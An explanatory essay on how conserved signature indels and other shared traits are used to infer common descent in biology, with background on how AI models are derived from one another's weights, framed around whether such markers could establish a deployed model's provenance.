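# Conserved signature indels and AI model provenance: can shared markers show that a deployed model descends from another model's weights?

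## How shared traits reveal descent, and how AI models are made from one another

Phylogenetics is the branch of biology that reconstructs lines of descent. Biologists almost never see one species split into two, so they infer descent from the traits that species share. Some traits are much better evidence than others. Conserved signature indels, which are insertions or deletions at a fixed place in a protein, are among the better ones because the same one rarely arises twice.

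AI models can also descend from one another. Developers routinely make a new model by copying an existing model's weights (the numbers that determine what a neural network computes) and then changing them. Sometimes a company deploys a model without disclosing its provenance, meaning where it came from, or gives an account that others doubt. Can traits that the model shares with another show that it descends from that model's weights?

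### Trees, clades and the trouble with resemblance

An evolutionary tree is a branching diagram. Its tips stand for species, and each fork, or node, stands for an ancestor whose descendants split into separate lines. The more recently two species' lines split, the more closely related they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* (2021) uses the example of a lungfish, which is more closely related to a frog than to a pufferfish because the lungfish and frog lines meet at a more recent node. An ancestor together with all its descendants forms a clade. Mammals are a clade, but flying four-limbed animals are not, because birds and bats evolved flight separately.

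An evolutionary tree does not show any living species as the ancestor of another. *Understanding Evolutionary Trees* (2008) lists the belief that it does among ten common misreadings. Chimpanzees and humans, for example, are close relatives, but their common ancestor was neither a chimpanzee nor a human. The same mistake is easy to make with AI models, where the accusation is usually that model B came from model A, but the evidence may only support that both came from a common source.

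Grouping things by how alike they are can mislead about descent. Similar surroundings can produce similar bodies in lines with no recent common ancestor. Linnaeus, who grouped by likeness, put whales with the fishes in 1735 and moved them in 1758. Lines also change at different speeds. *Understanding Evolutionary Trees* explains that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards, but don't look it because the bird line changed a great deal while the crocodile line changed little.

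In the mid-twentieth century, biologists disagreed about whether to classify organisms by ancestry or by overall similarity. The pheneticists favored similarity because they doubted that anyone could know ancestry well enough to base a classification on it. The German entomologist Willi Hennig held that organisms are more closely related the more recently they shared a common ancestor, and his side largely won. His central insight was that only some similarities are evidence of kinship.

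### Ancestral and derived traits

Within a group, a trait is ancestral if the group's common ancestor had it, and derived if it arose later. A lizard and a cat both have four legs, but so did the ancestor they share with snakes, so the legs are no evidence that lizards are more closely related to cats than to snakes. Evidence of closer relationship comes from a shared derived trait, or synapomorphy, which arose in the common ancestor of some members of the group and passed down to them.

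Velasco (2013), in *Philosophy and Phylogenetics*, gives an invented case that shows how much the two ways of grouping can differ. Species A, B and C are compared on twenty traits, all absent in their common ancestor. Fifteen of the traits occur only in A, four occur only in A and B, and one occurs only in B and C. B therefore matches C on sixteen traits and A on only four. But fifteen of B's matches with C are traits that both lack, as their ancestor did. These matches are evidence that A changed a lot, not that B and C share any history that A does not. Of the five traits that can bear on which species are most closely related, four link A with B and one links B with C.

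In *Abriß der phylogenetischen Systematik*, Hennig and Schlee (1978) set out Hennig's two-step procedure for assessing a shared trait. The first step is to determine whether the trait is ancestral and, if so, to discard it. The second is to determine whether a derived trait arose once, in an ancestor that only its bearers share, or several times independently. They thought the first step often easy and the second sometimes very hard, and they warned against treating "derived" as if it already meant "inherited together". A trait that arose more than once, or that a line lost and later regained, is a homoplasy. A structurally rich trait is a better candidate for single origin than a simple one, because a simple trait is more likely to evolve twice.

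Whether a trait is ancestral also depends on the level of the tree being examined, so a marker works at only one level. Fur distinguishes mammals from other vertebrates, but it is ancestral within mammals, so it can't show whether a seal is more closely related to a bear or to a whale.

Biologists usually distinguish ancestral traits from derived ones by using an outgroup, a relative that other evidence already places outside the group under study. If the outgroup and some members of the group share a trait, the trait is probably ancestral. *Archaea*, a paper on the early history of those microbes, lists the three accepted methods: outgroups, fossils, and the way traits appear as an organism develops.

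The choice of outgroup can change which groups appear to be related. One study of barnacles and their relatives used a single outgroup sequence and concluded that two groups were closely related, although their anatomy contradicted this. *Visualizing differences in phylogenetic information content of alignments* traces the error to old DNA similarities that the outgroup also partly shared. When other researchers added more outgroups, the false pairing disappeared.

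### A worked tree, and the rule behind it

The animals and traits here come from a table in Stratton (2011), in *Phylogenetic History*, a teaching text. The frog is the outgroup.

| | Scaly skin | Fur | Four legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog (outgroup) | no | no | yes |
| Lizard | yes | no | yes |
| Snake | yes | no | no |
| Cat | no | yes | yes |

With the frog fixed outside the group, only three trees are possible: lizard with snake, lizard with cat, or snake with cat. These trees differ in how many changes they require. Fur appears only in the cat, so it requires one change on any tree. The frog has four legs, so legs are ancestral and the snake line lost them, which is also one change on any tree. If lizard and snake are each other's closest relatives, scales need to arise only once, in their common ancestor. On either of the other trees, scales must arise twice, or arise once and then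 vanish in one line. The lizard-with-snake tree therefore requires three changes in total, and the other two require four each because of scales. A trait helps to choose between trees only if it is derived and at least two members of the group, but not all, have it.

Choosing the tree with the fewest changes is the method of parsimony. It earns its keep when traits conflict. Stratton compares bear, seal, whale and cow, with a kangaroo as outgroup. Seals and whales share life in the water. But seals share two kinds of teeth with bears, and whales share a long skull with cows. A tree on which mammals entered the water once needs seven changes in these traits; one on which seals and whales did so separately needs five. So parsimony counts aquatic life as the homoplasy. (The counting gets heavy quickly. Ten species allow more than 34 million trees.)

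In *The Logical Basis of Phylogenetic Analysis*, Farris answered critics who said that parsimony assumes homoplasy is rare. He argued that minimizing a quantity does not presuppose that it is small, just as a statistician who fits a line by minimizing the leftover scatter does not assume that there is little scatter. For Farris, each extra origin of a trait is an excuse for setting evidence aside, and a good hypothesis needs few excuses that nothing else supports.

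That answers the crude version of the objection, but Velasco raises a stronger one. Plain parsimony gives every change equal weight, even though some changes are more probable than others. The number of limbs an animal has is a far better guide to its kinship than the number of teeth, which is a better guide than the number of hairs. When two lineages have both changed quickly, they can share more traits by chance than by inheritance, and parsimony then picks the wrong tree. Most biologists now use likelihood methods, which calculate how probable the observed data would be on each tree, given a model of how traits change that must be roughly right. With either approach, the most useful traits are those that rarely change and rarely change in the same way more than once.

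This reasoning requires copying, with changes that later copies keep, but the things copied need not be alive. *Phylogenetic Analysis Shows That Neolithic Slate Plaques from the Southwestern Iberian Peninsula* applies it to engraved stones, and linguists have applied it to language families.

### How developers make one model from another

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers used in those operations. A large language model has billions of weights. Before training, a program sets them to random numbers, which is called initialization. Two developers who draw their random numbers separately start with different weights even if their model designs are identical. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The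 training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text.

Few developers want to pay to train a model from scratch twice, so they modify existing models instead. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights, for instance to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. *Model Merging* (2026) describes it as substantially cheaper than training a comparable model from scratch. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, using integers or other discrete values instead of precise decimals. *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) reports that this loses very little accuracy. Pruning makes the network smaller by deleting parts of it. Some methods remove rows and columns from its tables of weights, while *GPTailor* (2025) cuts out layers and joins the rest.

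A merge combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest recipe takes two models of the same design and blends them number by number:

*w*<sub>merged</sub> = *α* · *w*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *α*) · *w*<sub>B</sub>

where *α*, between 0 and 1, sets the share that comes from model A. This can run on a home computer, and according to *Model Merging* roughly 30% of the models on one public leaderboard were merges. Other recipes do no blending at all. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) stacked layers from the base version of Meta's LLaMA 2 and layers from its chat version, with no averaging, rescaling or further training. Each layer in the result is a plain copy from one parent or the other. Since the chat version is itself a fine-tune of the base, this crossed a model with its own parent, which a plant breeder would call a backcross.

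Distillation, unlike the other methods, does not require copying weights. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the black-box form, the developer sees only the teacher's answers to queries, not its internals. The student can still end up behaving much like the teacher.

These operations can accumulate over generations. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. One modest family, descended from a model in IBM's Granite series, had 147 members across five generations. The base model had eighteen direct offspring, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations. A merged model has more than one parent, so a family that includes merges is not a tree. Laufer and colleagues left merges out when they measured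 family resemblance.

Two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more, on average, than either resembled the parent, which should worry anyone who hopes to infer kinship from similarity. The comparison used each model's descriptive data, such as licence, language and task, so it does not establish whether the weights follow the same pattern. Developers push sibling models in the same direction, much as life in water gave Linnaeus's whale the shape of a fish.

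Those family trees also depend on what uploaders chose to declare. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) used the same July 2025 snapshot, with about 3 million recorded links between models, and found that around 60% of the models handling both images and text had no recorded parent. Some of those may be new, but Cebrian points out that many such models reuse an existing language model as a component, so a blank field is poor evidence that someone trained a model from scratch. Where the records are unreliable, evidence of descent has to come from the model itself.

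### What an outsider can see

The amount of evidence available depends on access to the model. When a developer releases a model as files, anyone can download the weights, compare them number by number with another model's, and run the network on any input while inspecting the intermediate calculations. This is called white-box access. It doesn't necessarily include the training data or a log of the training, which many developers keep private.

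Outsiders can reach other models only through an API, which lets them send text to a program on the company's computers and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities the model gave to particular words. They can't see the weights, code or training data. This is called black-box access. The company may also add hidden instructions or filters around the model, or replace the model without notice, which makes the outputs harder to interpret. In a dispute, the accuser can often read every weight of its own model but can only query the suspected model.

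### Three different claims

The question is whether the markers shared by a deployed model B and an earlier model A show that some of B's weights were copied from A's, even if someone changed them afterward. This relation is weight descent, and people often confuse it with two other claims.

Two models are similar if they now match on some measurement of their weights or outputs. Similarity may be easy to establish and still provide little evidence of their history. Two models can give similar answers because they trained on the same web pages, or because one was distilled from the other.

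Showing that one model descends from another's weights requires a shared trait that other histories would be unlikely to produce. Even a good marker may not show which model came from which. Suppose A and B are both fine-tunes of a public model C. They will share the markers of C's family, as two mammals share fur, though neither descends from the other. Only a marker that arose in A after it diverged from C could show that B came from A rather than directly from C.

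A claim that a model was stolen is a claim about permission as well as descent. A company that fine-tunes an openly licensed model makes a descendant without stealing anything. A stolen copy and a licensed copy of the same files are identical, so no measurement of the weights can tell them apart. An investigator needs licences, access logs and testimony about who took what to distinguish them.

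## What a conserved signature indel is and why it counts as evidence of common ancestry

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each of the twenty common kinds. Genes determine the order. When a cell copies its DNA, it sometimes makes an error, and if the cell survives, its descendants inherit the altered protein. The most common error is a point substitution, which replaces one letter with another. An indel is a rarer error that adds or removes letters.

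Most indels are of little use for working out descent. Radhey Gupta, a biochemist at McMaster University, has spent years looking for the few that are useful. In *Impact of Genomics on Clarifying the Evolutionary Relationships amongst Mycobacteria*, Gupta (2018) describes a conserved signature indel (CSI) as an indel that generally has a fixed length, sits at a specific position in a particular protein, and has conserved sequence on both sides. "Conserved" means that the letters are the same, or nearly the same, across many species. To be a signature of a group, the indel must also be unique to that group.

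Substitutions are much more common than CSIs, but each one is weaker evidence. A site in a protein can hold only twenty letters, and a site in DNA only four, so two lines of descent can easily arrive at the same letter independently. A later substitution can also restore the old letter. *Rare genomic changes as a tool for phylogenetics* (Rokas and Holland, 2000) suggests supplementing substitutions with changes that happen much less often. Its list includes signature sequences such as CSIs, insertions of mobile pieces of DNA, rearrangements of gene order in mitochondria, and changes to the genetic code itself.

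A CSI also differs from a signature protein, which is a whole protein found only in one group. *Protein based molecular markers provide reliable means to understand prokaryotic phylogeny* (Bhandari, Naushad and Gupta, 2012) uses both kinds of marker. A CSI is a change within a protein that species outside the group also have, so it can be compared with their unchanged version, whereas a signature protein has no counterpart outside the group.

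### Reading an alignment

To compare a protein across species, a program lines up the strings so that matching letters fall in the same column, and it fills the gaps in shorter strings with dashes. Here is an invented example.

```
Species A    GDKVLAEYPRSTNWGLKEAV
Species B    GDKVLAEYPRSSNWGLKEAV
Species C    GDKVLAEY----NWGLKEAV
Species D    GDRVLAEY----NWGLKEAV
Outgroup     GDKVLAEY----NWGLREAV
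```

Species A and B have four letters that the others lack. On each side of the gap, seven of the eight letters are identical in all five species, so the gap has only one sensible place, because sliding it one column either way would spoil a match. If the neighboring letters varied a lot between species, the program could place the gap in several positions about equally well, and two indels that happened at different places might line up as if they were one. Bhandari and colleagues require conserved flanks for this reason.

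The outgroup indicates which length is older. It lacks the four letters, so the simplest history is that an ancestor of A and B gained them, and the insertion is evidence that A and B belong together. If the outgroup had the four letters, the long form would be ancestral, and the simplest history would be that an ancestor of C and D lost them. The same four sequences would then be evidence that C and D belong together.

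With real proteins, it can take more work to establish which form is older. Gupta (2001), in *The branching order and phylogenetic placement of species from completed bacterial genomes*, discusses Hsp70, a protein that helps other proteins fold. It is 21 to 23 letters longer in bacteria with two cell membranes than in bacteria with one. Gupta argues that the extra letters are an insertion because the archaea, which serve as the outgroup, lack them. MreB also lacks them. It is a separate protein that resembles one half of Hsp70 and probably shares an ancestor with it, which makes it a kind of outgroup within the genome. Gupta's third argument, that a cell with one membrane is probably the older design, seems the most speculative.

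Insertions of different lengths can come from the same original insertion. In the enzyme 5′-nucleotidase, two genera of bacteria share an insertion of 13 letters, and a related genus has 11 letters at the same place. *Phylogenomics and Molecular Signatures for Species from the Plant Pathogen-Containing Order Xanthomonadales* (Naushad and Gupta, 2013) gives two possible histories. Either an ancestor gained 13 letters and one line later lost two, or an ancestor gained 11 and one line later gained two more. Both histories start with a single insertion, but the case for a single insertion depends on the similarity of the inserted letters as well as their position.

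### How researchers find one

The same 2013 study describes a complete search for a trait unique to the Xanthomonadales, an order of bacteria that includes many plant pathogens. Biologists had recognized the order mainly by its position in trees built from one RNA gene, and knew of no trait that all its members shared and other bacteria lacked. Naushad and Gupta looked for one as follows.

1. They started from the genome of one member, a strain of *Xylella fastidiosa* with 2,766 proteins. For each protein they searched a public database for homologs, meaning versions of the same protein in other species.
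2. Where they found close homologs in both the Xanthomonadales and several other kinds of bacteria, they took 10 to 15 sequences from different groups and aligned them. To count as close, a match had to be so good that a search of that size would turn up fewer than 10<sup>−20</sup> like it by chance.
3. They read the alignments by eye, looking for indels that only the Xanthomonadales had, or that only a few other species shared. An indel stayed in only if each side had at least five or six identical or conserved letters among the neighboring 30 to 50.
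4. This left about 150 candidates. For each one they searched the database again, using just the short stretch around the indel, and checked which species had it among the 500 best matches.
5. They dropped many candidates at this point. Some occurred in only one species or strain, some varied too much in length, and some had other indels in the same area that confused the comparison.

Thirteen of the indels turned out to be present in all 26 sequenced genomes from the order and in no other bacteria that the search found. Nine are insertions and four are deletions. The largest adds 18 letters to an enzyme that cells need to build proteins, but six of the thirteen add or remove just one letter. (The claim that other bacteria lack them extends only to the sequences in the database at the time.)

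Some CSIs mark smaller groups inside larger ones. Fifteen more indels occur in all the sequenced Xanthomonadales except *Rhodanobacter*, so they probably arose after the *Rhodanobacter* line split off. Naushad and Gupta also built a tree from the sequences of 28 proteins, and *Rhodanobacter* was the earliest branch in that tree too. They excluded every position with a gap, so the indels can't have influenced the tree's shape. The agreement is therefore some evidence for this branching order, even though a few of the proteins, such as DNA polymerase I, appear in both analyses.

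### Animals, fungi and twelve amino acids

Biologists once classified fungi as plants. They later put animals, plants and fungi in separate kingdoms, but didn't settle which two were most closely related. Baldauf and Palmer (1993), in *Animals and fungi are each other's closest relatives*, found a clue in elongation factor 1-alpha (EF-1α), a protein that cells use to build other proteins. Here is part of their alignment.

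```
Clawed frog    GDNMLEPSPNMPWFKGWKITRKEGSGSGTTLLEALD
Baker's yeast  GDNMIEATTNAPWYKGWEKETKAGVVKGKTLLEAID
Thale cress    GDNMIERSTNLDWYKG------------PTLLEALD
Giardia        GDNIMEKSDKMPWYEG------------PCLIDAID
```

The frog is an animal, yeast a fungus, thale cress a plant and *Giardia* a single-celled parasite. Every animal and fungus in the study had the extra twelve letters, and none of the plants, archaea or six varied protists (mostly single-celled organisms that are not animals, plants or fungi) did. If animals and fungi did not share an ancestor of their own, then either an insertion of the same length occurred twice at the same spot, or an older ancestor had it and other lines each deleted exactly those twelve letters. Baldauf and Palmer thought both unlikely, because the size, place and sequence of the insertion are all conserved. The sequence is the weakest evidence of the three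 in the rows above, since frog and yeast match at only four of the twelve inserted letters, so the argument depends mostly on the size and place.

They then searched 24 other proteins for indels that any two of the three kingdoms shared. They found only three, all in the enzyme enolase and shared by animals and fungi. Each was one or two letters long, and two were in regions where other indels had occurred. Trees built from the sequences of four proteins also grouped animals with fungi, with support ranging from very strong for one protein to weak for another. The remaining 21 proteins, most sampled from few species, split about evenly between grouping animals with fungi and grouping animals with plants.

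A search of 25 proteins for indels at one of the deepest splits among complex organisms found four usable ones, in two proteins. Baldauf and Palmer concluded that indels are probably too rare for biologists to rely on consistently. Each indel is good evidence because indels are rare, but for the same reason there may be none at the branch being studied.

Later work supported the inference of a shared ancestor but extended it to a larger group. Steenkamp and colleagues (2006) sequenced EF-1α from several kinds of protist that other biologists had proposed as relatives of animals and fungi, and found the insertion in members of every kind. The insertion therefore marks the opisthokonts, a clade that includes animals, fungi and these protists. In their trees, the closest relative of fungi was a kind of amoeba called a nucleariid, not an animal. Animals and fungi were therefore closest relatives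 only among the organisms that Baldauf and Palmer had compared. *Parallel re-modeling of EF-1α function*, a later study, treats the insertion as a standard feature of opisthokonts and reports it in two more fungi.

### Classifying bacteria by their CSIs

Gupta's group has used CSIs to reclassify many bacterial groups. One was *Burkholderia*, a genus of more than 70 species, some of which cause lethal lung infections while others live harmlessly in soil. Several teams had built trees in which the genus fell into two main branches, but one team had declined to split it formally because no known discrete trait separated the branches. In *Molecular signatures and phylogenomic analysis of the genus Burkholderia*, Sawana, Adeolu and Gupta (2014) compared 45 sequenced species and found six CSIs that occur only in the branch containing the pathogens, and two that occur only in the mainly environmental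 branch. They proposed keeping the name *Burkholderia* for the first branch and moving the other species to a new genus, *Paraburkholderia*. The evidence for the environmental branch is weaker, and Sawana and colleagues noted that they had limited sequence data for it.

CSIs can also reveal that a species has a misleading name. In *Phylogenomic and Molecular Demarcation of the Core Members of the Polyphyletic Pasteurellaceae*, Naushad, Adeolu and colleagues (2015) found seven CSIs that mark the core species of the genus *Haemophilus*. *Pasteurella pneumotropica* also had these CSIs and fell among the *Haemophilus* species in the team's evolutionary trees, so the team recommended renaming it.

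Both studies used trees alongside the indels. A CSI divides species into those that have it and those that don't, but Bhandari and colleagues point out that this division alone often can't show whether the species that have it form a clade. They might all have kept an old form that other lineages lost. A tree built from other data helps tell the two cases apart.

### The argument, premise by premise

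Gupta argued in 2001 that when species share an indel of the same length at the same place in the same protein, with conserved sequence around it, the simplest explanation is that the indel arose once in a common ancestor and was inherited by its descendants. This conclusion depends on several premises and could be wrong if any of them is false.

The case for common ancestry depends mainly on how unlikely it is that an unrelated line would acquire an indel of the same length at the same place, not on how many indels the genome has overall. Such a repeat is plausibly rare because most changes to a region that has stayed nearly unchanged across distant species are probably harmful, so few indels there survive. But Gupta's statement of the rationale doesn't give a rate, and rates presumably differ between sites. In the 2018 review, Gupta also reports experiments confirming that several CSIs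 are important to the organisms that have them. This complicates the case, because natural selection could favor a useful indel in two lines separately.

The flanks must also be conserved so that the site can be compared across sequences. This is the easiest premise to check, because anyone can look at the flanks.

A shared indel is evidence of common ancestry only if it was inherited vertically, from parent to offspring. Bacteria sometimes pick up genes from unrelated organisms, along with any indels in those genes. Such an indel may still have arisen only once, but it tracks the history of the gene, not the species. The descendants must also have kept the indel, since a line that later lost it would appear to fall outside the group.

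If all of this holds, a single origin is the most parsimonious explanation. The evidence is stronger when the shared indel would be less probable without common inheritance, and when several indels indicate the same ancestry.

### Combining markers

Suppose that each marker has a 1 in 50 chance of appearing in two lines by coincidence. The figure is invented, and probably too generous to coincidence for a good CSI. If two lines share five such markers, and the markers are independent, the chance that all five are coincidences is

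(1/50)<sup>5</sup> = 1/312,500,000

or 1 in 312.5 million. Five pieces of modest evidence have become overwhelming.

The multiplication is valid only if the markers are independent, meaning that one coincidental match doesn't make the others more likely. If all five markers were in one gene, and that gene passed between unrelated species, a single event would have produced all five matches. They would then count as one marker, and the chance of coincidence would go back to 1 in 50.

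The animal and fungus indels show how much can depend on whether the markers are independent. Baldauf and Palmer had four, but three were in enolase. With the invented figure of 1 in 50 per marker, four independent markers would give a chance of 1 in 6.25 million. If the three in enolase moved together, they count as one marker, which leaves two in total and a chance of 1 in 2,500.

Even a small doubt about independence can dominate the result. Let *c* be the probability that the five markers moved together, so that

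chance of coincidence = *c* × (1/50) + (1 − *c*) × (1/50)<sup>5</sup>

If *c* is just 1%, the answer is about 1 in 5,000, and almost all of it comes from the first term. Adding a sixth or even a hundredth marker of the same kind would barely change it. Only markers that a single event could not have moved together would improve it much.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how researchers choose the markers. The figure of 1 in 312.5 million applies to five markers chosen in advance. Suppose instead that a researcher examines 150 independent sites, each with the same 1 in 50 chance of a coincidental match, and reports the ones that match. On average three will match by luck, and the chance of finding at least five is about 18%. Dagan and colleagues (2010) made a related criticism of Gupta's approach, which is that it does not use all the indels in the data. Real CSI searches are stricter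 than this example, since a candidate has to be present across a whole group and absent from hundreds of other sequences, but the number of markers found still means little without the number of sites searched.

One remedy is to fix the list of markers and then check it against new genomes. Gupta did something like this in 2001, using twelve indels from earlier work and all 41 bacterial genomes then complete. The indels implied an order in which the main bacterial groups had branched, and that order predicted which species should have each indel. Gupta counted no exceptions in more than 450 observations. The bacterium that causes Lyme disease has a second copy of Hsp70 that lacks the expected insertion, but Gupta attributed this to gene transfer and did not count it as an exception. The groupings also matched those from the standard RNA gene for 39 of the 41 species. How much this adds depends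 on how many of the genomes were new, because sequences that Gupta had used to choose the twelve indels could hardly have contradicted them.

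## When shared indels give the wrong answer

A search for CSIs discards any indel that also appears in unrelated species. That makes sense for finding good markers, but it means published CSIs can't show how often shared indels are misleading. Estimating that requires collecting indels by a fixed rule and keeping the ones that contradict the accepted tree.

Ajawatanawong and Baldauf (2013), in *Evolution of protein indels in plants, animals and fungi*, did this with a computer program called SeqFIRE. They selected 299 proteins from the complete protein sets of 35 species. Each protein was more than 250 letters long, occurred in nearly every species, and had no old duplicates that could be mistaken for the original. SeqFIRE marked the well-conserved stretches of each alignment and extracted the 4,707 indels between them. Most were complex, with several different versions at the same place,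 which suggests several separate changes. Only 901 were simple, meaning that each species either had the indel or didn't.

Of the simple indels, 550 occurred in only one species, and another 195 were hard to interpret because some species' sequences were missing. That left 156 that could be used to infer relationships. When Ajawatanawong and Baldauf placed these on the accepted tree, 87 (56%) occurred in species that were not close relatives. The other 69 each marked a clade.

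An indel counts as homoplastic here if it appears in any two unrelated groups among the 35 species, so adding species can only raise the number of known homoplastic indels. The chance that two unrelated species share a given indel is far lower than 56%. Still, the figure is a fair warning against relying on a shared indel without checking which other species have it.

The 69 good markers were also very unevenly spread. Fungi had 40, green plants had 13, and animals had one, even though animals were the best-sampled group. These proteins have changed unusually slowly in animals, which probably explains the shortage. Ajawatanawong and Baldauf concluded that simple indels in universal proteins are too rare and too prone to homoplasy to be the only data used to build a tree. They thought indels could test a specific hypothesis or add support to a tree built from other data.

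They also found more insertions than deletions, by an average of 2.31 to 1 among the indels that occurred in a single species. They attribute this to natural selection eliminating more deletions than insertions, because a deletion removes letters that may have acquired a function. The bias apparently doesn't favor insertions everywhere. *Systematic analysis of insertions and deletions specific to nematode proteins*, a survey of roundworm proteins, counted 10,132 deletions and only 3,507 insertions. The difference in rates matters whenever the outgroup leaves some doubt about which form is older, and plain parsimony ignores it.

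### Indels that arise more than once

Rifampicin, a tuberculosis drug, targets the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. In *Comparative Analysis of Evolutionary Distances Using the Genus Mycobacterium*, Zimenkov and Ushtanit (2025) point out that bacteria under pressure from the drug acquire insertions and deletions of several amino acids at or near the same four positions in *rpoB*, the gene for one part of that enzyme. These changes can help a cell survive the drug, so similar ones keep arising in separate strains. The region is well conserved in ordinary conditions, so checking for conserved flanks would not have revealed that the shared indels arose independently.

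The same protein contains one of the best markers that Gupta's group has found. Bhandari and colleagues describe an insertion of about 100 letters found in all of the more than 1,500 sequences from one set of bacterial phyla (the broadest divisions of bacteria) and in none of the more than 1,500 from other phyla. Unrelated bacteria seem unlikely to have gained that much extra protein at the same place by accident. A deletion of a few letters that helps a cell survive a drug is much more likely to arise repeatedly. So a protein's reputation is little help in judging whether a particular indel in it is a good marker.

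Bhandari and colleagues concede that some CSIs have arisen independently. When unrelated groups share a CSI, the researchers build a tree of the gene to check whether it moved between the groups. In many cases the tree does not support a transfer, and they infer that the indel arose separately in each group, presumably because it serves a similar function in both.

### Markers that disappear

A species that lacks a marker may have branched off before the marker arose, or it may have lost it. *Thermotoga lettingae*, a heat-loving bacterium, has only one of the 13 CSIs that the other sequenced members of its genus share. An early branch is much more plausible than twelve losses, and Bhandari and colleagues suggest moving the species to a genus of its own. If only one marker were missing, the two explanations would be about equally plausible.

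Clear cases of loss are easier to find with retroposons, pieces of mobile DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome. Doronina, Ogoniak and Schmitz (2023), in *Homoplasy of Retrotransposon Insertions in Toothed Whales*, looked for insertions shared by every member of a group of whales except one species nested deep inside it. They found five, of which Sowerby's beaked whale had lost three, and Cuvier's beaked whale and the baiji, a Chinese river dolphin, had lost one each. Each deletion was so precise that the site looked as if the insertion had never been there, so someone who examined only that site would have put the species outside the group it belongs to.

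### Genes that move between species

Several CSIs in the proteins GlyA and MurA occur both in the Chlamydiae, a group of bacteria that live inside other cells, and in some Actinobacteria, which are not close relatives. Trees of the two genes indicated that an ancestor of the Chlamydiae acquired both genes from Actinobacteria through lateral gene transfer, the movement of genes between species. The shared indels are therefore not evidence that the two groups are closely related.

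Some biologists think gene transfer is so common among bacteria and archaea that it has erased their evolutionary tree. By one estimate, about 81% of genes in these organisms have been transferred at least once. The first genome from the Thermotogae, the phylum that includes *T. lettingae*, became a leading example in 1999 because about a quarter of its genes had their closest known match in archaea. A later analysis lowered that figure to 11%, and other estimates put the transferred share of the genome at 6–7%.

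Bhandari and colleagues tested whether transfer had scrambled these genomes. If it had, Thermotogae should share CSIs with outsiders about as often as with each other. Of 85 genes with informative CSIs, at most 16 had crossed the phylum's boundary, even if transfer explains every match with an outsider. No outside phylum shared more than three of the CSIs, and usually only a few species in that phylum had them. On this view, inherited CSIs repeatedly support the same groups, while transfers produce misleading matches with many different ones.

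This is a good reply to the claim that no tree can be recovered. It doesn't contradict the 81% estimate, since a gene can move once in a few billion years, perhaps between near relatives, without carrying a marker from one major group to another. But it assumes that transfers are scattered, and sometimes they aren't. The same review describes 31 proteins shared by all the methane-producing archaea, even though these archaea fall into several separate clusters in evolutionary trees. Most of the proteins help to make methane, and their genes sit together in a few large blocks. Bhandari and colleagues think that different archaea probably acquired them by transfer. The 31 markers therefore agree on a group that isn't a clade.

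### Markers that looked exclusive

After biologists sampled more protists, the twelve-letter insertion in EF-1α no longer looked exclusive to animals and fungi. Ajawatanawong and Baldauf report that several variants of the insertion are now known, although it had seemed to be simply present or absent.

*Mycobacterium*, the genus that includes the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and leprosy, has provided a larger test. In *Phylogenomics and Comparative Genomic Studies Robustly Support Division of the Genus Mycobacterium*, Gupta, Lo and Son (2018) compared the genomes of 150 species. The trees they built from three sets of proteins, the largest with 1,941, agreed on five main groups. They also reported 172 markers, including both CSIs and signature proteins, that were specific to the whole genus or to groups within it. They therefore proposed splitting the genus into five, with only the group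 containing the major human pathogens keeping the old name.

Seven years later, Zimenkov and Ushtanit checked 27 of the markers, ten of them CSIs, against genomes from 402 species. These markers were supposed to identify two of the proposed genera and the slow-growing species as a whole. For each marker, they measured what share of the group has it (sensitivity) and what share of outsiders lack it (specificity).

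A two-amino-acid deletion in a protein called Cyc had a sensitivity of 64%, so more than a third of the group didn't have the marker that was meant to define it. A one-amino-acid deletion in another protein, PpsA, was missing from three whole clusters of species on the branch, and one cluster was an exception for a third marker, in PgsA. A deletion in LacI performed better, but many genomes had no LacI-like protein to check. Two CSIs for the group that includes the tuberculosis bacterium performed well.

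The signature proteins did worse, averaging 58% sensitivity and 87% specificity. A protein with exactly those figures would be about four and a half times as common inside the group as outside it. Its presence would still be evidence of membership, but weaker evidence than a trait presented as defining the group should provide.

Gupta has argued that even one-letter indels are reliable markers. The PpsA result is a counterexample, though one failure doesn't show how often such small indels fail. The re-test also left most of the 172 markers unexamined, including those for three of the five proposed genera.

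The dispute over splitting *Mycobacterium* is partly about descent and partly about how different two groups must be to count as separate genera. Zimenkov and Ushtanit rely on similarity for the second question. Bacteria from different genera usually match at less than about 94.5% of a standard RNA gene, but the largest group of fast-growing species matches other mycobacteria at 96.9% on average. This similarity is a reason not to call the group a genus, but it doesn't show whether the group is a clade. *Mycobacterium talmoniae* branches near two of the five proposed genera without fitting properly into either, so a consistent split would need a sixth. However, Zimenkov and Ushtanit think that one of the five groups, the one around *M. abscessus*, may deserve to be a genus. Databases and journals use both sets of names.

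Zimenkov and Ushtanit also thought that the genomes of 37 of their 402 species probably had the wrong species name in the public database. A wrong name can make a good marker appear to fail, or hide the failure of a bad one.

### A marker that is much harder to repeat

Retroposons avoid many of these problems. A protein indel is often only one or two letters long, whereas a retroposon insertion adds a long, recognizable stretch of DNA at one of a huge number of possible places. The lack of an insertion is always the ancestral state, so the direction of change is clear. *Incomplete Lineage Sorting and Hybridization Statistics for Large-Scale Retroposon Insertion Data* (Kuritzin, Kischka and colleagues, 2016) explains that insertion usually also duplicates 8 to 30 letters of the surrounding DNA. If two species have the same kind of retroposon, facing the same way, between the same duplicated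 letters, they almost certainly inherited it from a common ancestor.

An insertion's subtype and exact position can expose a false match. *Analysis of the human Alu Ye lineage* describes a spot in primate DNA where retroposons inserted three separate times, once in the line of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, once in Old World monkeys and once in New World monkeys. The three insertions are of different subtypes, and the first two are about 58 letters apart. A reader who missed these differences might count one shared insertion.

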